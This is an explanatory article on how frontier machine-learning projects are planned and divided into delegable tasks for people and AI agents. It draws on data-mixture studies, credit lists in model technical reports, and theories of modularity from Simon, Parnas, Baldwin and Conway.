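# Planning frontier machine-learning projects and splitting them into delegable tasks

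## What does it mean to split an ML research project into delegable parts?

A frontier machine-learning project is an effort to build, improve or understand one of the most capable AI models of its time. Such projects are too big for one person, so the leader divides the work into smaller tasks, assigns them to other people or AI agents, and combines the results to reach a decision. The quality of that decision depends heavily on how the leader divided the work.

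### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean text, code and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. Scoring a model on a set of tests is called evaluation, and a standard set of tests is called a benchmark.

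Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody trains a full-size model to try out each idea. Small experiments come first. A proxy experiment is a small, cheap run that predicts what would happen at full scale, and the small model in it is a proxy model. Data teams at frontier companies routinely make their choices this way, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*

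Much of this work now goes to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files and to write and run code, then looking at the output and deciding on its next step. An agent that divides work and assigns the parts to other agents is called an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are called sub-agents.

### Decomposition, delegable tasks and briefs

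Decomposition means dividing a project into smaller tasks and planning how to combine their results. A task is delegable if someone who didn't help plan the project can finish it from a brief (written instructions and context) and someone can check the result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes both conditions in its list of task properties. It calls them contextuality (how much outside history and knowledge the worker needs) and verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome). A formal mathematical proof is easy to verify because a program can check it, whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so delegating it requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. The paper also insists that delegation involves more than decomposition, since it transfers responsibility and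 authority and somebody has to monitor the work. A leader who divides a project well can still delegate it badly by handling these poorly.

A weak brief can lead sub-agents to duplicate work or research different topics. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends sub-agents to search the web. Each sub-agent turned out to need an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. The sub-agents read this in different but defensible ways, so one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

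### Planning and its three parts

Execution is carrying out a task whose goal and test of success are already set. Research planning sets them by framing the problem, choosing which tasks to run, and deciding what to do after the results. The line between the two is gradual. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates this with how employees' assignments change as they gain experience. A newcomer fixes an export button that somebody else has reported as broken. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under heavy load, and devises the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Research has a similar middle ground. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and separated the high-level planning of research directions from the detailed planning of experiments. People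 sometimes delegate the detailed planning, as when a student carries out an advisor's idea.

To illustrate the parts of the skill, suppose a team has four weeks to decide whether to adopt a new data mixture for its next large model. A data mixture specifies the share of training text that comes from each domain, such as web pages, code or scientific papers. With m domains, the mixture is a list of shares p₁, …, pₘ that add up to 1, and a training run on R tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes pᵢ × R of them from domain i. For example, a code share of 0.2 in a run of one trillion tokens means 200 billion tokens of code. The team is invented, but its methods and mistakes come from published work.

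The first step is to frame the question precisely. "Is the new mixture better?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify the model size, the tests or how large the improvement must be. A usable version is "Will the full-size model trained on the new mixture, after the training team has tuned it, beat the same model trained on the current mixture by enough to justify switching?" This framing already contains most of what the later tasks will need.

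Choosing tasks means deciding which experiments are worth the time and compute, what order to run them in, and how large to make them. Research taste, the judgment about which problems, proposals and results deserve further work, is most visible in these choices. Kanke (2026) points out in *rTaste* that a small experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance. For example, our team could easily spend a week confirming that training on a data mixture with more code makes a model better at code.

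Interpreting results means deciding whether to believe a number, what it implies for the original question, and what to do next. Suppose the new mixture does better on small models, but by no more than the difference between two identical runs. Someone has to decide whether the mixture has no effect, the study was too small, or the test was badly chosen, and each conclusion leads to a different plan for the third week.

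### A poor split and a good one

The project divides into five tasks: data cleaning, a 40-hour study with small proxy models, an extrapolation to full scale, an evaluation and a recommendation. Both columns below contain all five.

| Task | Poor split | Good split |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Clean the new data, and keep improving it during the study | Deliver a frozen version in week one, with a token count for each domain |
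| Proxy study | Train one size of model at the usual settings and report the winner | Train several sizes, with a learning-rate procedure that the training team accepts, and report every run |
| Extrapolation | Assume that the winner stays ahead | Estimate the gap at full size, with its uncertainty |
| Evaluation | Pick the tests once the models are ready | Fix the tests before the study, then use a larger run to check the extrapolation |
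| Recommendation | Summarise the other four reports | Adopt, reject or ask for more time, against a margin set on day one |

The columns differ in their interfaces. An interface is what a worker on one part of a project must know about another part for the two to work together. In the poor split, each worker can do a respectable job and the team can still reach the wrong answer.

A common procedure for the proxy study has three steps. Researchers train a "swarm" of small models on different mixtures of m data domains, fit a regression that predicts test performance from the domains' shares p₁, …, pₘ, and then search for the shares with the best predicted performance. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined this procedure in *Olmix* while developing the open Olmo 3 models. Their default is to train 3(m + 1) models of 30 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), or 75 models for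 24 domains. Models of 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as one-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89, but models of one million parameters were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.73. One billion parameters is still small by frontier standards, so these results support the method but do not settle the team's question.

Wang and colleagues describe a division of labour in which a data team compares datasets using identical training settings, then passes the best one to a training team, which tunes the settings to suit it. The dataset that gives the lowest error at the data team's fixed settings may not give the lowest error once the settings are tuned for each dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, the original did better at one learning rate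 (the setting that determines how far each training step moves the parameters) and worse at a slightly higher one.

They explain the reversal with a simplified single training step. At learning rate η, the step changes the error on held-out text by roughly −ηa + ½η²b, where a measures how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the held-out text, and b reflects the curvature of the error. When η is tiny, the ranking depends on a, but at ordinary values b can overturn it. They therefore train the proxies at a very low learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between small models and tuned one-billion-parameter models to above 0.95 across 23 data recipes. They call this a patch because they think teams should optimise data and settings jointly in the long run. On that view, the two jobs should not be split between separate teams, though the low learning rate makes the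 split workable.

Cleaning and mixing also depend on each other. Chen and colleagues report that while building successive Olmo models they kept adding, removing, revising and partitioning datasets, and each change could make the current mixture outdated. A mixture may also call for more text from a domain than exists, and heavy repetition harms the model, which is why the good brief requires token counts. If a domain changes late, the team can avoid recomputing the whole mixture. In a test with five successive updates, keeping the relative shares of the untouched domains and recomputing the rest captured 95% of the benefit of full recomputation with 74% fewer proxy runs. This works best when the changed and unchanged domains affect different tests.

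The extrapolation deserves its own task because the best mixture can change as models grow. Methods that transfer a mixture directly from a small model to a large one assume that the ranking of mixtures stays the same, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption, because it found that the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with model size while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. Extrapolation can still work. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), from Apple and Sorbonne University, fitted formulas to runs below one billion parameters and used them to predict the best mixture at eight billion. But fitting a trend requires results at several model sizes. If the proxy study used only one, whoever takes over in week three can't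 fit a trend and has little time to run more experiments.

Even the good split is open to a reasonable objection. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises dividing work by the context it requires and warns against separating successive phases of the same work, because each handoff loses information. The advice comes from experience with software agents, but it applies here. The handoff from cleaning to the proxy study is fairly safe, since a frozen dataset and a table of counts contain nearly everything that matters. The proxy study and the extrapolation require the same detailed knowledge of which runs went wrong and why, so one person or agent should probably do both.

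### Where planning falls in AI research and development

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a wider range of work, listing more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company in six categories. Its title refers to O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same list to classify what the company's coding agents do. The last two columns apply the list to the data-mixture project.

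| Phase | What it covers | In the data-mixture project | Planning or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, continue and fund | Spend four weeks on the question; later, adopt or reject | Planning |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choose model sizes, tests and the margin for adoption | Mostly planning |
| Build | Code and datasets | Clean the data, write the training scripts | Execution |
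| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Train and test the proxy models | Execution |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Fit the trend; judge whether to believe it | Both |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write the briefs and the recommendation | Both |

Planning happens at both the start and the end of a project, and high-level planning is only a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. However, the project's phases are a poor guide to dividing the work. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, which suits an organisation tracking automation. A team that gave each phase to a different worker would be dividing the project by type of work, which would add overhead at every handoff.

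### Why the matter is disputed

If planning is a separate skill, a model that does very well on ready-made tasks has shown that it can follow someone else's plan, but it might still be unable to run the four-week project. If planning is mostly the same ability applied for longer, success on ever longer tasks is good evidence that models will soon be able to plan too. Existing tests don't settle this, because benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and prioritising ideas (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

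Some of the best evidence that models are better at carrying out well-specified tasks than at choosing goals comes from Anthropic. It gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The goal and the measure are fixed in advance. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Yet the company still reports large gaps in its models' judgment when they have to choose goals. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that execution is advancing quickly on well-specified tasks, and that the harder problem is deciding which experiments to run, in what order, and how to interpret failures.

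The same Anthropic essay also presents the opposing argument, that most progress in AI is incremental and research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. Some results support this for the middle part of the skill, choosing what to run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to predict which of many candidate solutions was most promising without having to run them all. With these predictions, a research agent matched in about 15 hours what it otherwise achieved in 24. However, the agent was working on benchmark problems, which other people had already framed.

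Kanke had six frontier models invent experiments based on recent papers and rank them. The models' top choices matched the reviewers' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke did not show that these choices were better than picking the experiment each model had written down first.

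## How have large model projects been divided among people?

Leaders of large model projects divide months of work among dozens or hundreds of people. Many developers partly record this division in the credits of their technical reports, and a few have also published work logs.

### Credits by workstream

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) divides its credits into six workstreams, which are continuing areas of work with their own staff. The workstreams are pretraining, long context (handling long inputs), vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, and deployment. Each has core contributors, usually with a stated responsibility such as "Uptime and stability lead". The credits then list narrower groups for particular jobs, such as checking that the hardware computes correctly.

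For comparison, *Olmo 3* (2025), a later report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists nine roles. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists ten and covers six open models of up to 375 billion parameters. Both reports treat mid-training, a further period of training on more carefully chosen data, as separate from pre-training. Except in the last row, the table counts core contributors for GPT-4 and K2-Horizon, and everyone credited for Olmo 3. Someone who appears in several rows is counted more than once.

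| Work | GPT-4 | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Included in the next row | 10 acquiring, 14 curating | 11 |
| Pre-training methods and infrastructure | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Mid- and post-training data | Included in the next row | 27 | 17 mid, 30 post |
| Post-training methods and infrastructure | 23 | 16 | 17 |
| Evaluation | 14 | 23 | 20 |
| Deployment or inference | 19 | Not listed | 12 |
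| Other technical work | 14 vision, 4 long context | 5 computing infrastructure | 6 faster text generation |
| Roles that span workstreams | 24 watching the pre-training run, 9 the vision run | 5 technical leadership and cross-workstream work, 7 advising and management | 2 project management, 2 concept and leadership |

People working on K2-Horizon seem to have specialised in either data or training systems, with the data specialists continuing to work on data from one stage of training to the next. Of the 17 core contributors to its mid-training data, 14 also worked on its post-training data. Only one person is listed under both pre-training data and pre-training infrastructure, and that person was also one of the project's two leaders.

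That separation was weaker in the university's previous model, which Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) describe in *K2-V2*. Five of the eight people on training and infrastructure also worked on pre-training data. The number of technical workstreams rose from five to eight within a year, so specialisation may simply have come with a bigger team.

In a small project, role headings can divide the work by topic more than by person. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven roles, and one person appears in ten of them.

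### Why the lists are hard to compare

Developers use different rules to credit contributors, and the rules for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't show who worked on what. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) divides its credits into two kinds of leadership and two tiers of contributor. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sorts contributors by time, with core contributors having worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration and other contributors for at least a fifth.

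*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists contributors in three broad groups: about 150 people in research and engineering, about 30 in data annotation and 18 in business and compliance. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses similarly broad groups. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) identifies the workstream leads but not which workstreams they led. Some reports list only names, including *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

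The rule for listing contributors can change within one series of models. In January, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), on a Korean model, listed people only as core contributors or contributors. Seven months later, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grouped them into model engineering (18 people), data engineering (20), computing infrastructure (2) and business and compliance (3). Nobody appears in two groups, which could reflect either strict specialisation or a rule that each person is listed only once.

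Even a detailed contributor list omits most of what a planner would want to know: who chose the division, how often it changed during the project, and how much information had to pass between groups. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Arora, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) credit the project's success to fluid work across formal team boundaries. They could not fully capture this work, so they list each author's primary role. OpenAI credits one person with "authorship & credit attribution", and whoever compiles such a list can make the project look neater than it was.

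Papers rarely credit people for planning. *Olmo Hybrid* (Costello, Dasigi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, and describes each person's work in a sentence or two. One author "helped plan initial experiments and pretraining", another helped to plan the pretraining run and analyse its stability, and a third handled project scoping for a partner company. Two of the three also worked on the training code or post-training, or gave support during the run, so the planners in this project were not a separate group.

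### Which workstreams stand alone

The clearest examples of delegable tasks are those that outsiders completed. Collaborators at the company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX ran GPT-4's simulated bar exam. They needed access to the model and an agreed procedure, and could return a score. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk also tried to get the model to behave dangerously.

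Data annotation is also a good candidate for delegation, since annotators label examples according to written instructions. DeepSeek assigned it to a separate group. But the quality of the work depends on the instructions. OpenAI reported that when its instructions to labellers were underspecified, GPT-4 could behave in undesired ways on both safe and unsafe requests.

Computing infrastructure can also be a separate job. The five people who set up and supported it for Olmo 3 are not listed as contributors to any other part of the project, probably because their colleagues needed working machines but didn't need to know how to run them. Whether infrastructure is separate seems to depend on the size of the organisation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) credits the same four people with all five kinds of training work,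 from tuning the cluster to designing the model.

Evaluation is harder to separate from other work. A single test is easy to delegate, but 17 of the 23 people on Olmo 3's evaluation list also worked on something else, mostly data or training. K2-Horizon's developers evaluated their models throughout and used the findings in later data and training work. An outsider could run one of those tests but might not be able to decide how the result should affect later data.

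Sometimes a team can choose a method that makes the work easier to divide. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Merging the versions' parameters into one model took a few minutes and kept most of each version's gains. The merged model still had gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software, so the team added a final round of training on examples to fix them.

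Watching over a training run is a much poorer candidate for delegation. OpenAI calls this work "training run babysitting" and credits 24 people with doing it for pretraining alone. The 24 include 15 of the 18 core pretraining contributors, and all but one appear elsewhere in the pretraining credits. The uptime and stability lead also helped watch the vision run and worked on the main reinforcement-learning runs.

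Meta's experience with a 175-billion-parameter model, described in *OPT* (2022), suggests why so many of a model's builders would be involved in training it. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. For each manual restart, staff paused the run and tested the machines to find the faulty ones. The training error also diverged several times, rising when it should have been falling, and the team changed the training settings during the run. For example, it lowered the cap on the size of the gradient (the signal that determines each update) from 1.0 to 0.3.

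A team can write down part of this job in advance. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a model on 480 chips. A single failed chip stopped the whole run, so the developers kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use. When a machine failed, they replaced it and restarted from the last saved copy of the model. Somebody who had no part in planning the project could follow that procedure. A diverging training error is harder to assign in advance, because the cause might lie in the data, the hardware, the numerical precision or the settings, and it isn't clear beforehand whose knowledge will matter. The team also can't predict how much work there will be. The 176-billion-parameter model in *BLOOM* (2022) had one or two chip failures a week but only one sudden jump in its training error.

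The overlap in OpenAI's list could also come from shift work. A run that lasts for months needs somebody on duty at all hours, and a team might share the shifts even if each needed only one trained operator. The credits don't show which explanation is right, though Meta's mid-run changes to the settings favour the first.

### Projects that published their working process

The BLOOM paper gives the best public account of how a large model project was divided. BigScience, an open research collaboration, coordinated the project, and more than 1,200 people registered. They worked in 30 groups, each with chairs who organised the work on one aspect of the project. BigScience encouraged people to join more than one group so that they could share experience and information between groups. Most credit lists don't explain why people belonged to more than one group.

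Meta released the logbook of its OPT training run, so readers can follow problems day by day. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that developers rarely release such complete logbooks. A logbook is a good source on how people responded to trouble, but it begins once the main run has started, after the team has made its largest choices.

K2-Horizon's developers published far more material, including the logs of 58 training runs, 380 saved intermediate models, the training data and the code, so outsiders can check what the team ran and what happened. But the published training timeline leaves out the gaps between stages, which the team spent preparing data, running small experiments and waiting for machines. Much of the planning must have happened in those gaps.

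Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) focuses on the reasons for decisions. The company had trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, and it argues that ordinary technical reports show only what worked. It says they omit late-night debugging, sudden jumps in the training error and, in SmolLM3's case, a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across chips. Tunstall, one of the company's researchers, says in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

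The playbook recommends asking first why anyone should train the model, then what to build, and only then how. For SmolLM3, answering the first question removed a good deal of later work. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model was meant to run on users' own devices, which ruled out mixture-of-experts designs because they need a lot of memory, so nobody had to be assigned to compare them. Other choices needed an experiment. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a test of an alternative form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. A three-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens performed as well with it and used much less memory when generating text, so the team adopted it.

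Teams publish the options they rejected less often. DeepSeek described one in an appendix on training with 8-bit numbers, which take less computing power to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Its chosen method kept the training error within 0.25% of the 16-bit result on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. A simpler variant made the smaller model's training diverge. Without that report, another team might assign someone to try the same variant.

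### One decision, from question to adoption

The Olmo 3 team documented how it chose the data for the reinforcement-learning stage of its reasoning models. In this stage, a model attempts problems in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and is rewarded for good answers. The runs were too long and expensive for the team to try every combination of data and training method.

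The team split the question into three kinds of smaller experiment. It trained an intermediate version of the model on one dataset at a time and watched the test scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. It tested changes to the training algorithm mainly on mathematics. It also occasionally ran a full mixture to check that training stayed stable.

For the final run of the seven-billion-parameter model, the team took the most promising datasets and removed problems that were too easy, meaning the model solved them in more than five of eight attempts. It used roughly equal amounts of data from each domain, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following because those had looked most effective in the single-dataset runs. The run took about 15 days.

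The team needed the mixed runs because the datasets affected one another. When it trained only on instruction following, scores on that skill rose while scores on a chat benchmark fell. Training on the mixture avoided the trade-off. A leader who gave each dataset to a different person and then combined the best ones could have missed this interaction.

The team then used the same mixture for its 32-billion-parameter model because it lacked the compute and time to repeat the search. It also reused the problems it had filtered with the smaller model, although a problem's difficulty can differ between models. By contrast, K2-Horizon's developers chose their pre-training mixture using the benchmark scores they predicted at production scale rather than the scores they measured in small experiments, which led them to use more web text.

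## When can an ML project be cut into separate parts?

A project divides well when its parts affect one another only weakly and the people working on one part can learn what they need about the rest from a short, stable description. The Olmo 3 team's datasets met the first condition only partly, since training on instruction following alone lowered chat scores. The theory of when projects divide well predates modern machine learning and comes from the study of organisations and software.

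### The watchmakers and the safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose customers keep telephoning them. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so each watch takes 111 small assemblies.

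If each part added carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus completes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, while Hora completes a subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Tempus would take about 2,000 times as long per watch as Hora, roughly half of Simon's estimate of 4,000. Making n successful additions in a row, each with probability q, takes (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q) attempted additions on average. This is 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and 10.6 for each of Hora's assemblies, or about 1,170 for Hora's whole watch. Simon's rough method counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts at an assembly, although nine in ten attempts succeed and take the full ten.

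In an ML project, the equivalent of the telephone call is a discovery that spoils earlier work, such as a bug in a data filter. A frozen dataset resembles one of Hora's subassemblies, because a mistake elsewhere doesn't force anyone to rebuild it. But Hora had designed his watch so that each group of ten parts would hold together, and a research leader can't use the parable to determine whether a project has similarly stable parts.

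Simon's other example is closer to research because it involves a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 500. Testing one design choice in a small experiment is like listening for a click. It works only if the best option for that choice doesn't depend on the other choices.

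### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a perfectly insulated building in which good insulation separates the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference, the temperature of cubicle i changes at the rate Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ). In a table of rᵢⱼ that lists the cubicles room by room, all the large values fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

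Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved that each block in a system of this form behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, with r = 1 per hour through a partition and 0.01 per hour through the wall between each facing pair of cubicles. Temperature differences within a room halve about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the two rooms takes about 35 hours to halve. After a couple of hours, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe the whole building.

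The table of token counts that goes with the frozen data corresponds to the thermometer in the data-mixture project. This is an analogy, since a research project has no heat equation. Simon thought "application" was too strong a word for what such theories offer other fields.

He also allowed for an exception, consumption, which has strong links to nearly every other sector of an economy and so doesn't fit inside any one block. The learning rate plays a similar role in machine learning. Wang and colleagues varied batch size, weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters during training) and the number of tokens per parameter, and found that rankings of datasets were most sensitive to the learning rate. Because the learning rate affects almost every comparison a team might delegate, the team has to set a common policy for it before splitting up the work.

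### Hidden decisions and design rules

Software designers try to keep the links between parts weak. In the 1970s the computer scientist David Parnas argued that developers can work in parallel if each module (a separately built part) hides a design decision from the other modules' developers, an approach called information hiding (recounted in Colfer and Baldwin, 2016, *The mirroring hypothesis*). For example, if those developers don't know how a module stores its data, they can't write code that relies on the method, so the module's own developer can change it freely.

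Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark called the decisions that have to be public "design rules". *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes hidden modules, whose internal decisions don't affect other modules, from visible ones, which contain the rules the others must follow. In the data-mixture project, the rules would include the list of tests, the learning-rate procedure and the margin for adoption, while the layout of the training scripts can stay hidden.

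Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for dividing a design this way: keeping complexity manageable, allowing parallel work and leaving room for an uncertain future. One can calculate the value of the last. Suppose a team tries new versions of two parts, and each is equally likely to add or lose one point. If the team must accept or reject them together, it gains two points a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of half a point. If it can decide on each part separately, it gains an average of half a point on each, or one point in total. The calculation assumes that the two gains add up, which is the assumption most in doubt in machine learning.

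### A dependency matrix for the data-mixture project

A design structure matrix is a square table with the same tasks in its rows and columns. A mark means that the task in the row needs something from the task in the column. In the table below, ○ is a single handover, such as a file or a list, and ● is a continuing exchange. The two crosses mark dependencies that exist only in the poor split, where the cleaners keep improving the data in response to results and nobody picks the tests until the models are ready.

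| Task | Tests | Cleaning | Proxy study | Extrapolation | Check run | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tests | – | | ✕ | | | |
| Clean the data | | – | ✕ | | | |
| Proxy study | ○ | ○ | – | ● | | |
| Extrapolation | | | ● | – | | |
| Larger check run | ○ | ○ | | ○ | – | |
| Recommendation | | | | ○ | ○ | – |

The tasks appear in working order, so a mark above the diagonal means that an earlier task depends on a later one. Whoever does the earlier task then has to guess, wait or redo the work. Freezing the data and the tests removes both marks above the diagonal. The proxy study and the extrapolation form one of Simon's rooms and are best left to one worker, because a puzzling trend may call for more runs.

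The matrix also shows a fault in the original list of five tasks, which combined choosing the tests and doing the check run into a single task called evaluation. The proxy study depends on the tests, the extrapolation depends on the proxy study, and the check run depends on the extrapolation. The three tasks therefore form a loop, and none can finish first. Splitting evaluation into two tasks breaks the loop, even if the same person does both.

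The matrix is easy to draw once the planner knows the dependencies. In research, people often discover dependencies only when a result fails to hold, so the planner should expect to redraw the matrix.

### Conway's law

How a leader assigns people also shapes what they can discover. In a 1968 article, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. If two parts of a system have an interface, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on it. Conway described an organisation that assigned five people to a COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to an ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

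Melvin Conway concluded in "How Do Committees Invent?" (1968) that a leader who divides people into teams has already made some design decisions, and that each further delegation narrows the range of designs the teams can pursue. If a data team and a training team exchange only a finished dataset, they are unlikely to find a recipe that changes the data and the learning rate together.

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether the links between people match the links between technical parts. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% found strong support for a match, 22% found partial support and 8% found none. But among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, which were mostly in software, 56% found no support. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let people in such projects coordinate without formal ties. Large model projects are also mostly software,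 which may be why the Olmo 2 team could rely on work that crossed its formal boundaries.

Firms that match their teams closely to the parts of the current design can miss innovations that rearrange those parts. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Clark gives the example of the Chevy Vega, a small car that shook itself apart on the test track because its makers' unwritten knowledge of packaging came from big cars. In fast-moving industries, Colfer and Baldwin favour giving people knowledge beyond the part they work on. For an ML team, this would mean that the data specialists understand how the training team tunes a model, even if they never do it themselves.

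### How strongly do changes to a model interact?

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on experience at Google and is pessimistic about separating the parts of an ML system. Its principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model shift, retraining may change how the model uses every other input. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, data selection and nearly any other adjustment. Even correcting a miscalibrated input can do harm, because a model trained on it has probably learned to compensate for the error and will get worse if the input is fixed without warning.

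They also explain why information hiding works less well in machine learning than in ordinary software. A strict boundary requires somebody to specify what a part should do, and people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify without data. As one remedy, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input until somebody has checked the new version, though this sometimes means working with stale data. The frozen dataset in the good split uses the same technique.

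The principle gives no effect sizes, but a team can measure them. Suppose a model scores 50 on a benchmark, and two changes each raise the score to 52 when tested alone. With both, the model scores 51. The interaction is the actual gain minus the sum of the separate gains, or 1 − (2 + 2) = −3 points. A leader who gave the changes to two people and adopted both on their advice would expect 54 but get 51, which is worse than either change alone. Ten possible changes have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so a team can rarely test them all.

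*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five popular changes on a small language model with about 51 million active parameters. Testing every combination would have required 32 configurations, so Sengupta ran a balanced selection of 16 and repeated each with a different random seed. The table gives the average effect of each change on the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. Differences smaller than about 0.004 could be noise.

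| Change | What it does | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of 32 small sub-networks | −0.098 |
| Muon | Uses a different rule for updating the parameters | −0.051 |
| Hybrid layers | Replaces six of eight attention layers with a running memory | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | Rescales the model's internal signals at more points | −0.019 |
| Attention gate | Filters the output of attention, at the cost of narrower layers elsewhere | +0.002 |

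The large gains were mostly additive. The biggest pairwise interaction was between Muon and the hybrid layers. By Sengupta's figures, Muon reduced the loss by about 0.063 without those layers and 0.038 with them, so it was still well worth using. Interactions could change whether a smaller modification was worth keeping. Someone assigned to test only the gate would have recommended it, because it reduced the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model, but it gave no average benefit across the combinations.

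Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate from others. For example, the apparent interaction between Muon and the hybrid layers could partly come from a three-way interaction among the remaining changes, and repeating the runs wouldn't separate the two. Sengupta needed 32 training runs for five changes, which is feasible with small models but not at full size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found stronger interactions when they measured gains as compute savings. Multiplying the savings from individual improvements predicted that a modern model would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network. It actually needed 7.9 times less. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains become sums, the measured improvement was about two-thirds of the predicted one. The separate tests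 correctly showed that the combined improvements would help, but a compute budget based on them would have been too small by a factor of about 2.7.

Mixtures of training data show a similar pattern. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted models to 512 small training runs. The simplest model predicts a score of Σβᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is a domain's share of the data and βᵢ is its fixed effect. A fuller model adds terms βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ for pairs of domains. The simplest model recovered most of the ranking of mixtures at up to one billion parameters. The pair terms also carried information, however, and only 64 mixtures were available to check the largest size.

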